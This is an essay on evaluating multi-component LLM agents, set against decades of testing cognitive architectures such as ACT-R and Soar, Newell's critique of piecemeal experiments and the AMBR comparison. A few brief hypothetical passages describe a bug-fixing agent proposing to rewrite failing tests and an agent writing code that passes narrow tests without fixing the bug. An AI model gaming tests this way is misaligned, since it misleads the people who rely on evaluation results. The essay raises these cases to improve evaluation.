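# Evaluating LLM agents built from many components: lessons from the testing of cognitive architectures

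## Cognitive architectures, agent scaffolds and what it means to test them

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text, to carry out a task over many steps. Ordinary software around the model supplies its instructions, lets it search files or run commands, keeps notes between steps and decides when to stop. A cognitive architecture is an older kind of program that cognitive scientists write to express a theory of the human mind's fixed structure, including which memories it has, how it learns and what determines its next step. In both kinds of program, many parts produce the behaviour together, so it is hard to tell from the behaviour alone what each part did. Cognitive scientists spent decades on this problem, and people who build LLM agents now face a similar one.

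### Soar and ACT-R

Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2021) defines a cognitive architecture as the memories, data formats, processes and interfaces that stay the same across tasks. Learning can add content to the memories, but it cannot change which modules there are or how they connect. Taatgen and Anderson's *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* explains that the name comes from computer architecture. Just as a computer can run any program, a cognitive architecture can run a model of any task once someone adds the knowledge the task requires. To add up columns of figures, for example, it needs simple addition facts and rules for starting on the right and carrying. The architecture then predicts reaction times, errors, choices, eye movements and brain activity, and researchers compare these predictions with measurements of people.

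Many architectures store know-how as production rules, which pair a condition with an action. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. When two rules apply at once, the control structure determines what happens, rather than the rules themselves, and Newell argued that a theory of the mind has to specify that structure.

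ACT-R, the architecture that Anderson, Bothell and colleagues set out in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, has separate modules for vision, hand movements, remembered facts and the current goal. Each module passes information through a buffer that holds one item, called a chunk. The production rules respond only to what is in the buffers.

Suppose a person has memorised pairs of words and numbers, including "vanilla–7", and now sees the word "vanilla". The goal buffer records that a test is under way, and the visual buffer holds the word. One rule's conditions match these contents, so it fires and requests the word's partner from declarative memory, the store of facts. The memory module finds the pair and places it in the retrieval buffer. A second rule matches the new buffer contents and sends the hands a command to type 7. According to ACT-R, each cycle of matching, firing and updating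 takes about 50 milliseconds, and only one rule fires per cycle. With practice, ACT-R merges the two rules into one that goes from "vanilla" to typing 7 without retrieval.

When several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, *U = PG − C*. Here *P* is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the cost, usually in time. Random noise shifts the utilities from cycle to cycle, so a worse rule sometimes wins. This small piece of control structure yields numerical predictions. In one experiment participants guessed which of two buttons would light up, when one had a 90% chance and the other 10%. The model has one rule per button, with equal costs, and chooses the likelier button with probability

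$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(P_1 - P_2)G/t}}$$

where *t* measures the noise. Anderson and colleagues estimated *G/t* from the data at 2.25. Once learning has brought *P*₁ to 0.9 and *P*₂ to 0.1, the formula gives 0.86, which is near the habit psychologists call probability matching: people tend to choose an option about as often as it pays off.

Soar, which Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, instead chooses between operators, its units of action. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply the selected one. If the rules propose nothing or leave a tie, Soar registers an impasse and opens a subproblem, where it chooses operators in the same way until it reaches the missing decision. It then builds a new rule from the steps that led to that decision, so that the same impasse need not arise again.

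ACT-R is meant mainly for modelling human behaviour, and Soar mainly for building capable artificial agents. Laird attributes design differences between them to these aims. ACT-R restricts working memory, the information available for the current decision, to a fixed set of buffers. Soar does not limit working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but human lapses of short-term memory harder to reproduce.

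### How an LLM agent works

The explicit comparison between these architectures and LLM agents goes back to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which starts from a formal similarity between production rules and language models. Production rules began as a way of rewriting one string of symbols as another. A language model, given a text *X*, assigns a probability to each possible continuation *Y*, so it acts like a huge set of rules of the form *X → XY* from which it draws one at random. The model keeps nothing between calls, so other software has to hold the state of the task and choose the next call. Sumers and colleagues describe that software in terms from cognitive architectures: a working memory, long-term memories for past episodes, facts and procedures, and a decision cycle that proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one.

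This surrounding software is the agent's scaffold. Many authors call it a harness, and some use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run begins, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops the distinction because agents reassemble those contents while they run. Both words can therefore refer to the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to have at least a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's input, and one control that works even if the model disobeys its instructions. It treats multiple cooperating agents as optional. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is the infrastructure that gives tasks to an agent and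 grades the results.

A component is any separable part of an agent: the model, a prompt, a tool, a memory store, a rule that determines what runs next, or a subagent. A subagent is a model call or loop with its own role and instructions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run.

An agent that fixes bugs might have a planner that reads the bug report and lists the steps, a searcher that finds the relevant code, a coder that edits it, and a checker that runs tests on the result. Real systems are similar. In *HyperAgent* (2024), a planner delegates to a codebase navigator, an editor, and an executor that reproduces the problem and runs the tests. The scaffold in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) has an explorer that summarises the code for the others, while a patch editor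 and a tester work in parallel and exchange messages.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide a scaffold into six interfaces. Suppose the bug report complains that a calendar library rejects 29 February:

| Interface | What it does | In the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Converts raw feedback into a form the model can use | Cuts a long error log down to the lines that name the failing function |
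| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and notes for the next model call | Gives the coder the bug report, its step of the plan and the searcher's findings |
| Control | Coordinates model calls, retries, delegation and stopping | Runs the searcher before the coder, and the coder again if tests fail |
| Act | Maps the model's output to an operation on a tool or the environment | Turns the coder's proposed change into an edit of a file |
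| Update | Saves memory and files for later steps | Stores the names of the files that the searcher found |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets, checks and the final handover | Blocks edits to the test files and ends the run when the budget is spent |

In symbols, the environment emits a raw signal *x* at step *t*. The scaffold combines it with stored memory *μ* to form an observation *o*, then builds a context *c* from the goal *g*, the observations so far and the memory. The model *M* generates a proposal *y* from that context:

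$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The proposal is still only text. The scaffold inspects it and executes the actions it approves, if any, and the results feed into the memory for the next step. If the coder proposes to rewrite a failing test, the Govern interface blocks the edit, so the proposal appears in the trajectory but the repository doesn't change. Anyone describing the coder's behaviour has to say whether they are counting proposals or executed actions.

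The repository and the standard of success are both outside the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues write the agent as *H*[*M*], a scaffold *H* applied to a model *M*. They run several models in several scaffolds to compare the pairings.

### Three claims about an agent

Suppose the bug-fixing agent resolves 60 out of 100 reports. That figure is direct evidence for only one of the three claims people may take it to support.

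The claim that the agent performs well is about outcomes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an outcome as the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the bug fixer, an evaluator can run the agent on a fair sample of bugs and check the final state of the repository with tests that the agent could not edit. The evaluator doesn't need to examine how the agent works internally.

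Claiming that an agent succeeds by the mechanism its design describes, for instance that its plan directs the repair, goes further than claiming that it succeeds. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) prints the prompts for a bug-fixing agent that could succeed without following its plan. The prompts tell the planner that its plan is final, with no replanning. But they tell the executor, which carries out the steps, that each step is "a HINT, not a rigid script" and that it should ignore any step that does not match what the fix needs. This may be a sensible way to fix bugs, but the success rate then combines runs that followed the plan with runs that discarded it. Evidence for the mechanism has to come from trajectories that show whether the edits follow the plan or, better, from experiments that substitute a bad plan and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

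A causal claim explains a particular behaviour. Suppose the agent's patch makes the calendar accept 29 February in every year, and the checker passes it. The planner may have left out a step for ordinary years. The searcher may have missed the function that identifies leap years, or the coder may have ignored it after the searcher found it. The checker may have run only the one test that the bug report suggested. Several of these may be true at once, and fixing any one might have prevented the error. A trajectory records the order of events, but attributing the error to the checker requires comparable runs in which only the checker differs. Evaluations seldom include such runs. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (Souza and Machado, 2026) argues that evaluations often don't show which component failed and why, and cites an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied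 almost exclusively on overall accuracy or success rates.

None of the three claims implies the others. For example, an agent can follow its design exactly but fix few bugs, and a checker can raise the average score but cause one embarrassing failure.

The same separation appears in the testing of cognitive architectures. People who have memorised sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" take longer to recognise a sentence if they have learned three facts about the hippie instead of one. Anderson and colleagues fitted an ACT-R model to recognition times over ten days of practice, and its predictions correlated with the data at 0.986, so the model as a whole matches behaviour. The model also assigns a constant 597 milliseconds to reading the words and pressing the key, and the remaining time to memory retrieval, so it attributes the slowing to retrieval. The mechanism it proposes is that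 the association between a concept and each fact is weaker when there are more facts. The close fit is good evidence that the model describes the times, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because, as Taatgen and Anderson warn, several different models might produce the same behaviour.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Agents are in one respect far easier to study than human minds, because researchers can read and edit the system they are studying. They can change one line of an agent's scaffold and run the agent again on the same bug, and nobody can do the equivalent with a person. Researchers can also edit an ACT-R model, but the model is a hypothesis about the mind, so editing it doesn't change the mind itself.

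This advantage has practical limits. Gertler and colleagues point out that much scaffold design is hidden in controller code, and that scaffolds change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools and settings, during a run. A rerun is informative only if someone recorded which version ran. Even with identical code, the model samples its output at random, so a difference between one run before a change and one run after it is weak evidence of the change's effect.

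The model at the centre is also much harder to interpret than the code around it. A production rule does what its text states, but a language model, as Sumers and colleagues note, consists of billions of parameters that no one can read that way, and a prompt can only influence it. For example, instructions may forbid the coder to touch the tests, and the coder may propose changing them anyway. Reading the scaffold therefore shows the control structure the builder intended, but not what the model does inside each call. Researchers have to infer that from the agent's behaviour, much as psychologists infer hidden processes in people.

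A term shared by cognitive architectures and LLM agents is weak evidence that findings about one apply to the other. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared mechanisms in ten cognitive architectures with those in eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. It judged many of the similarities to be independent convergence, with no documented inheritance, though the coding is provisional and was done by a single coder. "Memory" in an agent may mean a saved checkpoint, a log of events or a searchable store. In ACT-R, a fact's history of use governs both whether it can be retrieved and how long retrieval takes, so a finding about ACT-R's memory does not apply to a database just because both are called memory. The problems of testing transfer more readily because they can arise in any system whose parts interact and whose output is easier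 to observe than its workings.

Finally, an agent need not resemble a human to succeed. Doing arithmetic instantly and without error would be good in an agent, but an ACT-R model that did so would fail as a model of people. Success is therefore simpler to define for agents, but evaluators lose a source of evidence, because human response times and errors help psychologists rule out mechanisms that merely get the right answer. Soar has had to meet both standards. It normally needs to learn a rule only once, which suits an agent, but when Laird's group tried to match human skill learning closely, they had to modify the architecture so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

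## Why experiments on single parts did not add up

Response times and errors can rule out mechanisms only if researchers apply the results of many experiments to one theory. Allen Newell argued in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) that experimental psychologists were not doing this. The paper is his commentary on a symposium that included several of his favourite experimenters. He praised their work but could not convince himself that thirty more years of equally good papers would add up to a science of the mind.

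### Phenomena and oppositions

In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and then followed up with further experiments, including probability matching, the moon illusion, and people's better recall of the last items they hear. He also listed 24 pairs of opposing ideas that drove much of the research. For example, researchers asked whether the mind processes items one at a time or in parallel, whether memories decay or other memories interfere with them, and whether there is one memory store or separate stores for the short and long term.

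The title refers to the parlour game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can halve the possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one object from about a million. This works only if the answers stay settled, and Newell thought that in psychology "matters simply become muddier and muddier".

Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear one series of items in the left ear while hearing another in the right. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. In 1958 Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch attention between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. As Newell was preparing his comments, *Science* published another explanation, by Wingfield and Byrnes. They proposed that items fade with time, and that the order of reporting matters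 because it changes how long each item must be remembered. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article would not settle the matter, because a new explanation could challenge one result without having to account for the others.

Newell also thought that too much information was lost from one paper to the next. A later paper would cite an experiment as evidence for, say, two memory stores, but leave out the timing, instructions and materials. Readers then couldn't tell whether two experiments agreed, conflicted or measured different things. He wanted a stricter rule, under which anyone challenging one finding would also have to account for a substantial part of the existing pattern of results.

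Newell hoped that experiments would continue and that the list of phenomena would double in ten years. He also thought that artificial intelligence, his other field, was accumulating results, because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. Work on LLM agents accumulates results in this sense too. But researchers can build a program that does more than the last one without learning why it does more, and Newell thought psychology lacked that kind of knowledge.

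### One task, several methods

Newell began his diagnosis with the fact that people can choose how to do a task. A person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the mind together limit the methods available, and the chosen method determines what the person does. He concluded that experimenters must know which method the participant is using and must never average results across methods.

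A method may rely on knowledge that the experimenter did not mean to test. David Klahr studied subitizing, the rapid judgement of how many objects are in view when there are few. One of his response times was a little low. He suggested that participants knew there were never more than five objects, so they could stop early when they got to five. The low time would then reflect what they knew about the experiment as well as how fast they perceive number.

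Averaging can produce a pattern that is true of nobody. Suppose that each learner knows nothing about an item until a single moment of insight, after which they always get it right, and that each trial gives those who have not yet learned it a one-in-four chance of that insight. The share of learners who know the item after *n* trials is

$$1 - 0.75^n$$

which gives 25%, 44%, 58% and 68% after the first four trials. The curve rises smoothly, as if learning were gradual, although every learner went from nothing to perfect in one step. Newell called the averaging of such one-shot learning curves the classic violation of his second rule.

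Klahr's data showed how much the rule could matter. In one analysis, response time rose by 66 milliseconds for each additional object. When Klahr kept only the responses that one participant made without eye movements, in a single fixation, the increase fell to 25 milliseconds per object. Treating 66 milliseconds as the time a basic mental operation takes would have been wrong by a factor of more than two. Since the second analysis also narrowed the data to one person, eye movements may not account for the whole difference. Newell asked whether even the 25 milliseconds had "touched bottom", or whether more methods remained mixed together.

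His other explanation for the lack of progress was that theories left out the control structure, the rules that decide which operation comes next. In his example, the programming language Fortran, addition and the sine function are operations, while the order of statements, the loops and the branches determine when each operation runs. Someone who knows only the operations cannot say which sequences are possible. Atkinson and Shiffrin's influential 1968 theory of memory described the memory stores in quantitative detail but had no general account of control, so each task needed a separate model. If a prediction failed, a theorist could change the control process and keep the stores. Describing a bug-fixing agent as a planner, a searcher, a coder and a checker leaves the same gap if it omits the rules for when each one runs, because the description fits both an agent that always follows its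 plan and one that ignores it.

Newell suspected that psychology had a harder job than other sciences because one person can do the same task in radically different ways. *Friends and Foes of Theory Construction in Psychological Science* agrees that many of the problems he raised persist, but attributes them to obstacles that every science faces in testing theories against data. If so, identifying each participant's method would help but not be enough, since rival theories could still predict the same results.

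### Newell's three remedies

Newell's first proposal was that psychologists build complete processing models, which are programs that carry out the experimental task. He thought flow diagrams left too much open because nobody could run them. William Chase and Herbert Simon's work on chess came closest to what he wanted. Their theory described how masters perceive the board as familiar patterns, but it did not yet explain why masters play better. Perhaps each pattern brings a particular move to mind. Newell wrote that to test this, someone would have to build a program that chose moves this way and see how well it played.

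Several programs may perform the same task, so a complete program doesn't by itself show which method people use. But each program predicts how much time and memory the task will take, and experimenters can compare those predictions with people's performance. Newell likened finding the mind's control structure to working out a computer's machine language from the output of its programs, without seeing the code. He thought this was possible with a large and varied enough set of tasks.

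Another remedy was to take one complex task and analyse all of it. Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis did this in part for mental multiplication, with problems such as 17 × 638. His model had at least half a dozen parameters, including the times needed to perform an operation and to move information in and out of memory. He measured each parameter in small independent studies and used those values in the model, rather than adjusting the parameters until the model's total times matched people's. The studies therefore had to fit together, because a wrong value from one would make the prediction for the whole task wrong.

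An evaluator could test an agent in the same way. Suppose that, in separate tests, the searcher finds the right function for 80% of bugs, and the coder repairs 75% of bugs when given the right function. If the coder always fails without the right function, and the two parts work together as they did apart, the agent should fix 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the bugs. If it fixes only 45%, either the parts affect each other in some way that the separate tests missed, or the bugs that the searcher can locate are harder than average to repair. The evaluator could not have learned this from the 45% alone.

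Newell knew of no complete success with this approach, which he attributed to nobody having really tried it. He suggested chess as the task, but said the choice hardly mattered as long as the task forced the studies to fit together.

Newell also proposed that psychologists keep their many small experiments but build one program to perform them all. The program would have to take in the instructions for each experiment as well as do the task. Soar and ACT-R grew into programs of this kind, although comparing whole architectures brought its own difficulties. A general-purpose LLM agent can already read the instructions for many tasks and attempt them. But Newell wanted a single program so that success on one task would constrain the explanation of the next. A builder who rewrites the prompts, tools and control rules for each benchmark removes that constraint, as memory theorists did when they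 wrote new control processes for each experiment.

### Simon's case that results do cumulate

Six years after the symposium, Herbert Simon, who had written *Human Problem Solving* with Newell, answered that there was a way to win the game. He was still optimistic in 1992, when his paper *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* called it a myth that psychology goes round in circles, with each school of thought destroying the last. Simon argued that computer models let psychologists organise many experiments around the mechanisms that produced the results, and pointed out that decades-old studies of verbal learning had been used to test a modern program.

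One of his examples shows how results from separate experiments can combine. Alan Baddeley had found that short-term memory holds its contents for only about two seconds without rehearsal. Other experiments had found that it takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar chunk, such as a word, from long-term memory, and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. If people can hold only what they can rehearse in two seconds, the longest list they can remember has *C* chunks and *S* syllables such that

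$$2000 = 300C + 80S$$

This gives a span of about 5.3 words for one-syllable words and about 3.7 for three-syllable words. Experimenters can check both figures by asking people to repeat lists of words. As in Dansereau's thesis, the numbers come from earlier measurements, so the law could easily have failed.

Simon agreed with Newell that the different methods people use for a task should be kept apart. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, some people plan in their heads, while others look at the disks and work out the next move from what they see. Simon wanted a theory to include a program for the method a person is using and to specify when they will use it. The theory would then also have to explain how often people choose each method.

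Much of Simon's evidence consists of programs that carry out whole tasks, as Newell had asked for. It is good evidence that Newell's remedies can work, but weaker evidence for the usual practice he criticized, deciding one opposition at a time. A working program also proves only that a strategy is sufficient for the task. As Simon said of the Tower of Hanoi, it takes extensive observation to find out how often people use a strategy.

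### Integrative experiment design

Fifty years after Newell's paper, *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the social and behavioural sciences still had the problem he described. Its example is whether people working as a group outperform the same number of people working separately. After a century of research, the findings still conflict. The experiments used different tasks, group sizes, incentives and time limits, and no one had described these choices in a common format, so reviewers cannot tell which of the differences caused the conflict.

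Their alternative, integrative experiment design, starts by listing every feature of an experiment that might matter. Each feature is one dimension of a design space, and every possible experiment is a point in that space. Researchers then run experiments at many points, fit a model that predicts the results at points they haven't tried, and test those predictions with new experiments.

With *D* features that each have two settings, there are 2^*D* possible experiments, which is 256 for eight features and more than a million for 20. Research on groups might need about 50 features. Since nobody can run every experiment, Almaatouq and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample, then using the model to choose the most informative experiments to run next.

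Some earlier studies went part of the way towards testing effects across many conditions. Baribault and colleagues re-examined a finding that cues people cannot consciously see affect whether they favour speed or accuracy. They varied 16 features over nearly 5,000 small experiments, and found the effect only where people could see the cue. Peterson and colleagues collected decisions on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, and found that people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains varied with the kind of gamble. Textbooks treat this tendency as a general fact about decisions.

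*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example so far. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where the research was done, describes it as the first empirical demonstration of the method. In a public goods game, players decide how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In some versions, they can also pay to punish those who contribute little. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game over 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Depending on the features, punishment raised the players' welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. Two careful experiments could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about punishment, each correct for the version of the game it tested.

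Critics replied in commentaries published alongside the original proposal. According to Almaatouq and colleagues' response, Kellen and colleagues argued that ordinary experiments had added up well in some fields, such as human memory, and that conflicting results might come from hidden conditions or from different phenomena. Almaatouq and colleagues accepted that there were successes, but repeated their original complaint that ordinary experiments are bad at finding hidden conditions. Baron objected that many experiments aim to show only that an effect exists, not how general it is. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that behaviour has so many causes that almost any plausible effect exists somewhere, so showing that one exists adds little. The punishment study supports that reply, because punishment can both help and hurt, and knowing this is not much use without knowing the conditions for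 each.

Mandel was more pessimistic and suggested that so many causes may interact that no result generalises to any other condition. Almaatouq and colleagues conceded that this could be true of some topics, but argued that their method would at least reveal it, because the model's predictions for new conditions would keep failing.

The philosophers Eugene Vaynberg, Kate Hoffman and colleagues raised a harder problem in their commentary. Two laboratories may both say they measured "social perceptiveness" but mean different things by it. Their experiments would be close together in the design space without being comparable. A map of agent experiments would have the same problem with a dimension called "memory", since builders use that word for different things. Researchers have to agree on what the labels mean before they can use such a map to compare experiments.

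Cost is a practical objection to large integrative experiments. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that one might cost $2 million, while a conventional research programme that explores about 100 points over several decades costs tens of millions, mostly in labour. The comparison is rough and assumes that a single study could replace most of the programme. But agents are cheaper to test than people, and an evaluator can set many of the features in software.

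A design space also does not by itself satisfy Newell's rule about averaging, because participants choose their own methods even when experimenters set the incentives and group size. Two people in the same condition may do the task differently, and the result for that condition is then an average over methods.

### Averaging over methods in LLM agents

An agent can also do the same task in several ways, even with the same model, prompt and tools. For example, the bug-fixing agent's executor was free to treat the plan as a hint.

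Suppose that a bug-fixing agent has two methods. Sometimes it first writes a test that reproduces the bug, and then edits the code until the test passes. On these runs it fixes 90% of bugs. On other runs it edits the code straight after reading the report, and fixes 30%. If *p* is the share of runs on which it reproduces the bug first, its overall success rate is

$$S = 0.9p + 0.3(1 - p)$$

With an even split, the agent fixes 60% of the bugs, although neither method has a success rate close to 60%. The table compares this version of the agent with two later ones.

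| Version | Runs that reproduce the bug first | Success when reproducing first | Success when editing directly | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| New prompt | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| New model | 30% | 95% | 40% | 56.5% |

The new prompt raises the score by 18 points only because it makes the agent choose the better method more often, without making it any better at either one. A developer who mistook the higher score for an improvement in the agent's code editing might spend time on the wrong part of the prompt.

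The new model is better at both methods, but its overall score is lower because it edits directly more often. An evaluator can calculate how much each change contributed by weighting the changes in success rate by each method's average share of runs, and the changes in share by each method's average success rate. The higher success rates add 8 points and the shift toward direct editing subtracts 11.5, for a net fall of 3.5. Someone who saw only the overall scores might reject the new model, even though instructing it to reproduce bugs first might have made it the best of the three.

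An unchanged score can also hide changes. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of bugs when it reproduces them first and 30% when it edits the code directly. If the success rate of direct editing rose to 50% while the share of runs that reproduce the bug first fell from 50% to 25%, the agent would still fix 60% of the bugs overall.

The overall score is still useful for predicting how many bugs the agent will fix, and 60% is the right figure as long as the new bugs resemble the ones in the test. But the mix of methods matters for this prediction too, because it may change with the kind of bug. If bug reports from real users seldom explain how to trigger the bug, the agent might reproduce it on only 20% of runs. Its success rate would then be 42%, even if each method worked as well as before.

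It is easier to tell which method an agent used than which method a person used. Klahr had to infer from response times that his participants stopped counting at five, whereas an agent's trajectory records every test it ran and every edit it made. An evaluator could classify a run as "reproduced first" if the agent ran a test that failed because of the bug before it changed any code. It is best to set this rule before looking at which runs succeeded. Otherwise the evaluator may label a run "reproduced first" because it succeeded, which would make that method look better than it is.

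The categories also have to include methods the evaluator did not intend. An agent might discover that the tests check only the date in the bug report, and write code that handles only that date. It would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Klahr's participants could take a similar shortcut because they knew there were never more than five objects. If evaluators count these runs together with real repairs, a rising score could mean that the agent is getting better at fixing bugs or at passing the tests without fixing them.

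Even after sorting, a difference in success between two methods may not be due to the methods. The agent may reproduce a bug before fixing it mainly when the bug is easy to reproduce, and such bugs may also be easy to fix. Suppose half the bugs are easy, and the agent reproduces only those first and fixes 90% of them. If the same method would fix only 40% of the hard bugs, using it on every bug would give an overall success rate of 65%, rather than the 90% seen in the sorted runs. To measure the effect of the method itself, an evaluator can choose the method at random for each bug, instruct the agent to use it, and check in the trajectory that it did.

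## Comparing whole architectures on the same tasks

Once Soar and ACT-R could each perform many tasks, researchers needed a way to judge an architecture as a whole. Specialists tended to judge it only by results from their own field, which the computer scientist Steven Vere called the "attack of the killer bees". In 1992 he proposed a Cognitive Decathlon, in which architectures would compete on their total score over many events, so an architecture would not have to beat the best specialised model in any one event.

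### The Newell Test

In 2003 John Anderson, who had led the development of ACT-R, and Christian Lebiere proposed a list of events for such a decathlon. They called it the Newell Test because they drew its twelve criteria from lists Newell published in 1980 and 1990. Nine criteria describe what a human mind can do. The other three require the mind to develop as a child grows, arise through evolution and run on a brain.

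Newell complained that psychologists rarely asked whether a person with the memory their theory described could function intelligently. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people recall from a list, but imply that they have too little memory to follow a story. Anderson and Lebiere considered such a theory wrong, however well it fitted the experiment.

They graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, a family of neural networks in which simple units learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

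| Criterion | Proposed measure | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything, but with human-like failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people, given its own timing assumptions? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour serve a purpose in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
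| Dynamic behaviour | Can it run agents that cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Does it explain what related phenomena are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the varieties of human learning? | Better | Better |
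| Development | Can it account for how abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its components map onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

The grades compare each theory only with itself. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so the table cannot show which theory did better overall. Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, but the two did not think they should grade their own theory against a rival.

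The reasons for the grades are more informative than the grades themselves. ACT-R specifies how long each step takes, so a modeller can add up the steps and compare the total with human response times. The step times imply, for instance, that nobody can see a signal and press a button in under 100 milliseconds. Connectionist modellers often used an arbitrary formula to convert a network's activity into a response time, and their models usually covered only one step of a task, leaving out the time to see the stimulus and move the hand. Connectionists had done more on language, where their networks reproduced children's habit of adding regular endings to irregular verbs. It was still an open question whether ACT-R could process language as fast as people do.

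Anderson and Lebiere admitted that some grades were largely subjective, especially those for development and evolution, for which they could hardly name a satisfactory measure. In *Commentary on Anderson & Lebiere*, Tadepalli objected that such grades can't be used to choose between two architectures. Tadepalli also doubted that the criteria could rule anything out, because architectures are high-level languages for writing theories and any of them can simulate another.

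The psychologist Richard Young replied that architectures need "compliancy" more than they need the ability to compute anything. Schultheis's *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* explains compliancy as how closely a model keeps to the spirit of its architecture. A modeller could make ACT-R do almost any task with enough clever programming, but the result might have little to do with ACT-R's account of the mind.

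The Newell Test is most useful for finding what an architecture's builders have neglected. Anderson and Lebiere graded the two theories from existing research, most of which had tested them on different tasks.

### The AMBR comparison

A direct comparison requires several teams to model the same task and the same people. Gluck, Pew and Young, in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (2005), describe two projects from the 1990s that came close. One funded models of human learning in three different settings, but its funding ended before the final comparison. The other asked the builders of working-memory models the same theoretical questions, but let each choose their own task.

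The Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project tested people and models from four cognitive architectures on the same task, a simplified air-traffic-control simulation. The US Air Force Research Laboratory managed the project and provided most of the money. BBN Technologies, a research company, designed the experiments, supplied the simulation and collected the human data. Four teams then built models using ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar, which combines Soar with the perceptual and motor systems of the EPIC architecture. A panel of experts compared the models afterwards.

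The first experiment tested multitasking. In *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, Gluck and Young (2001) reported that all four models approximated the trends and average levels in the human data, although each architecture handled multitasking differently. The data therefore gave little reason to prefer one architecture's account over another's. The teams had also received the human data before they built their models, so they knew what results to match.

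For the next experiment, the organisers added a learning problem and withheld some of the results. Gluck and Pew describe the design in a later report, also titled *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*. Pilots asked to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from experience which requests to accept. Whether to accept a request depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence around it. Each of these had two possible values, so there were eight combinations.

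For some participants, a single property determined the right answer. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, and a third group had to memorise the answers because there was no rule. Participants handled 16 altitude requests and also had to hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to neighbouring controllers. Combining the three kinds of category with the three workloads gave nine conditions, with ten people in each. After an hour of training on the controls, every participant worked through eight ten-minute scenarios.

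The organisers compared the models with people on several measures, including errors on the altitude requests, missed or incorrect handovers, and response times. They also collected workload ratings from the models. Using several measures makes an accidental match less likely. For example, a model might learn the categories at a human rate only by spending far longer than a person on each request. It would match the errors but not the response times.

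The teams received the human learning data as soon as BBN had collected them, while they were still developing their models. The organisers therefore expected the models to fit those data fairly well. They withheld the human results of a transfer test, which measured how well the models' predictions generalised.

Suppose one model stores every aircraft it has seen, and another works out a rule. A modeller might get both to produce the same learning curve, but they could make different predictions about unfamiliar cases. If the modeller has not seen the human answers, a correct prediction is evidence for the mechanism that produced it. Once the answers are available, the modeller can revise either model to match them. The revised fit is not a prediction, so the revision would need another new test.

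AMBR could not fully separate the quality of an architecture from the work of its team. The EPIC-Soar team reused its air-traffic model almost unchanged and added an existing Soar model of concept learning. This came fairly close to Newell's hope for one program that performs many experiments, because the team had not written either part for the new data. But the project also led some teams to add category learning to architectures that lacked it. Although this served AMBR's aim of improving the architectures, they were changing while the organisers compared them.

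In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, Taatgen and Anderson find the same difficulty with TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. Soar models flew about 100 aircraft in a military exercise with 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles, and their behaviour seemed human-like. The pilot had more than 8,000 production rules, based on expert advice and standard military doctrine. Its success could be due to Soar, the skill of the modellers or the quality of the advice.

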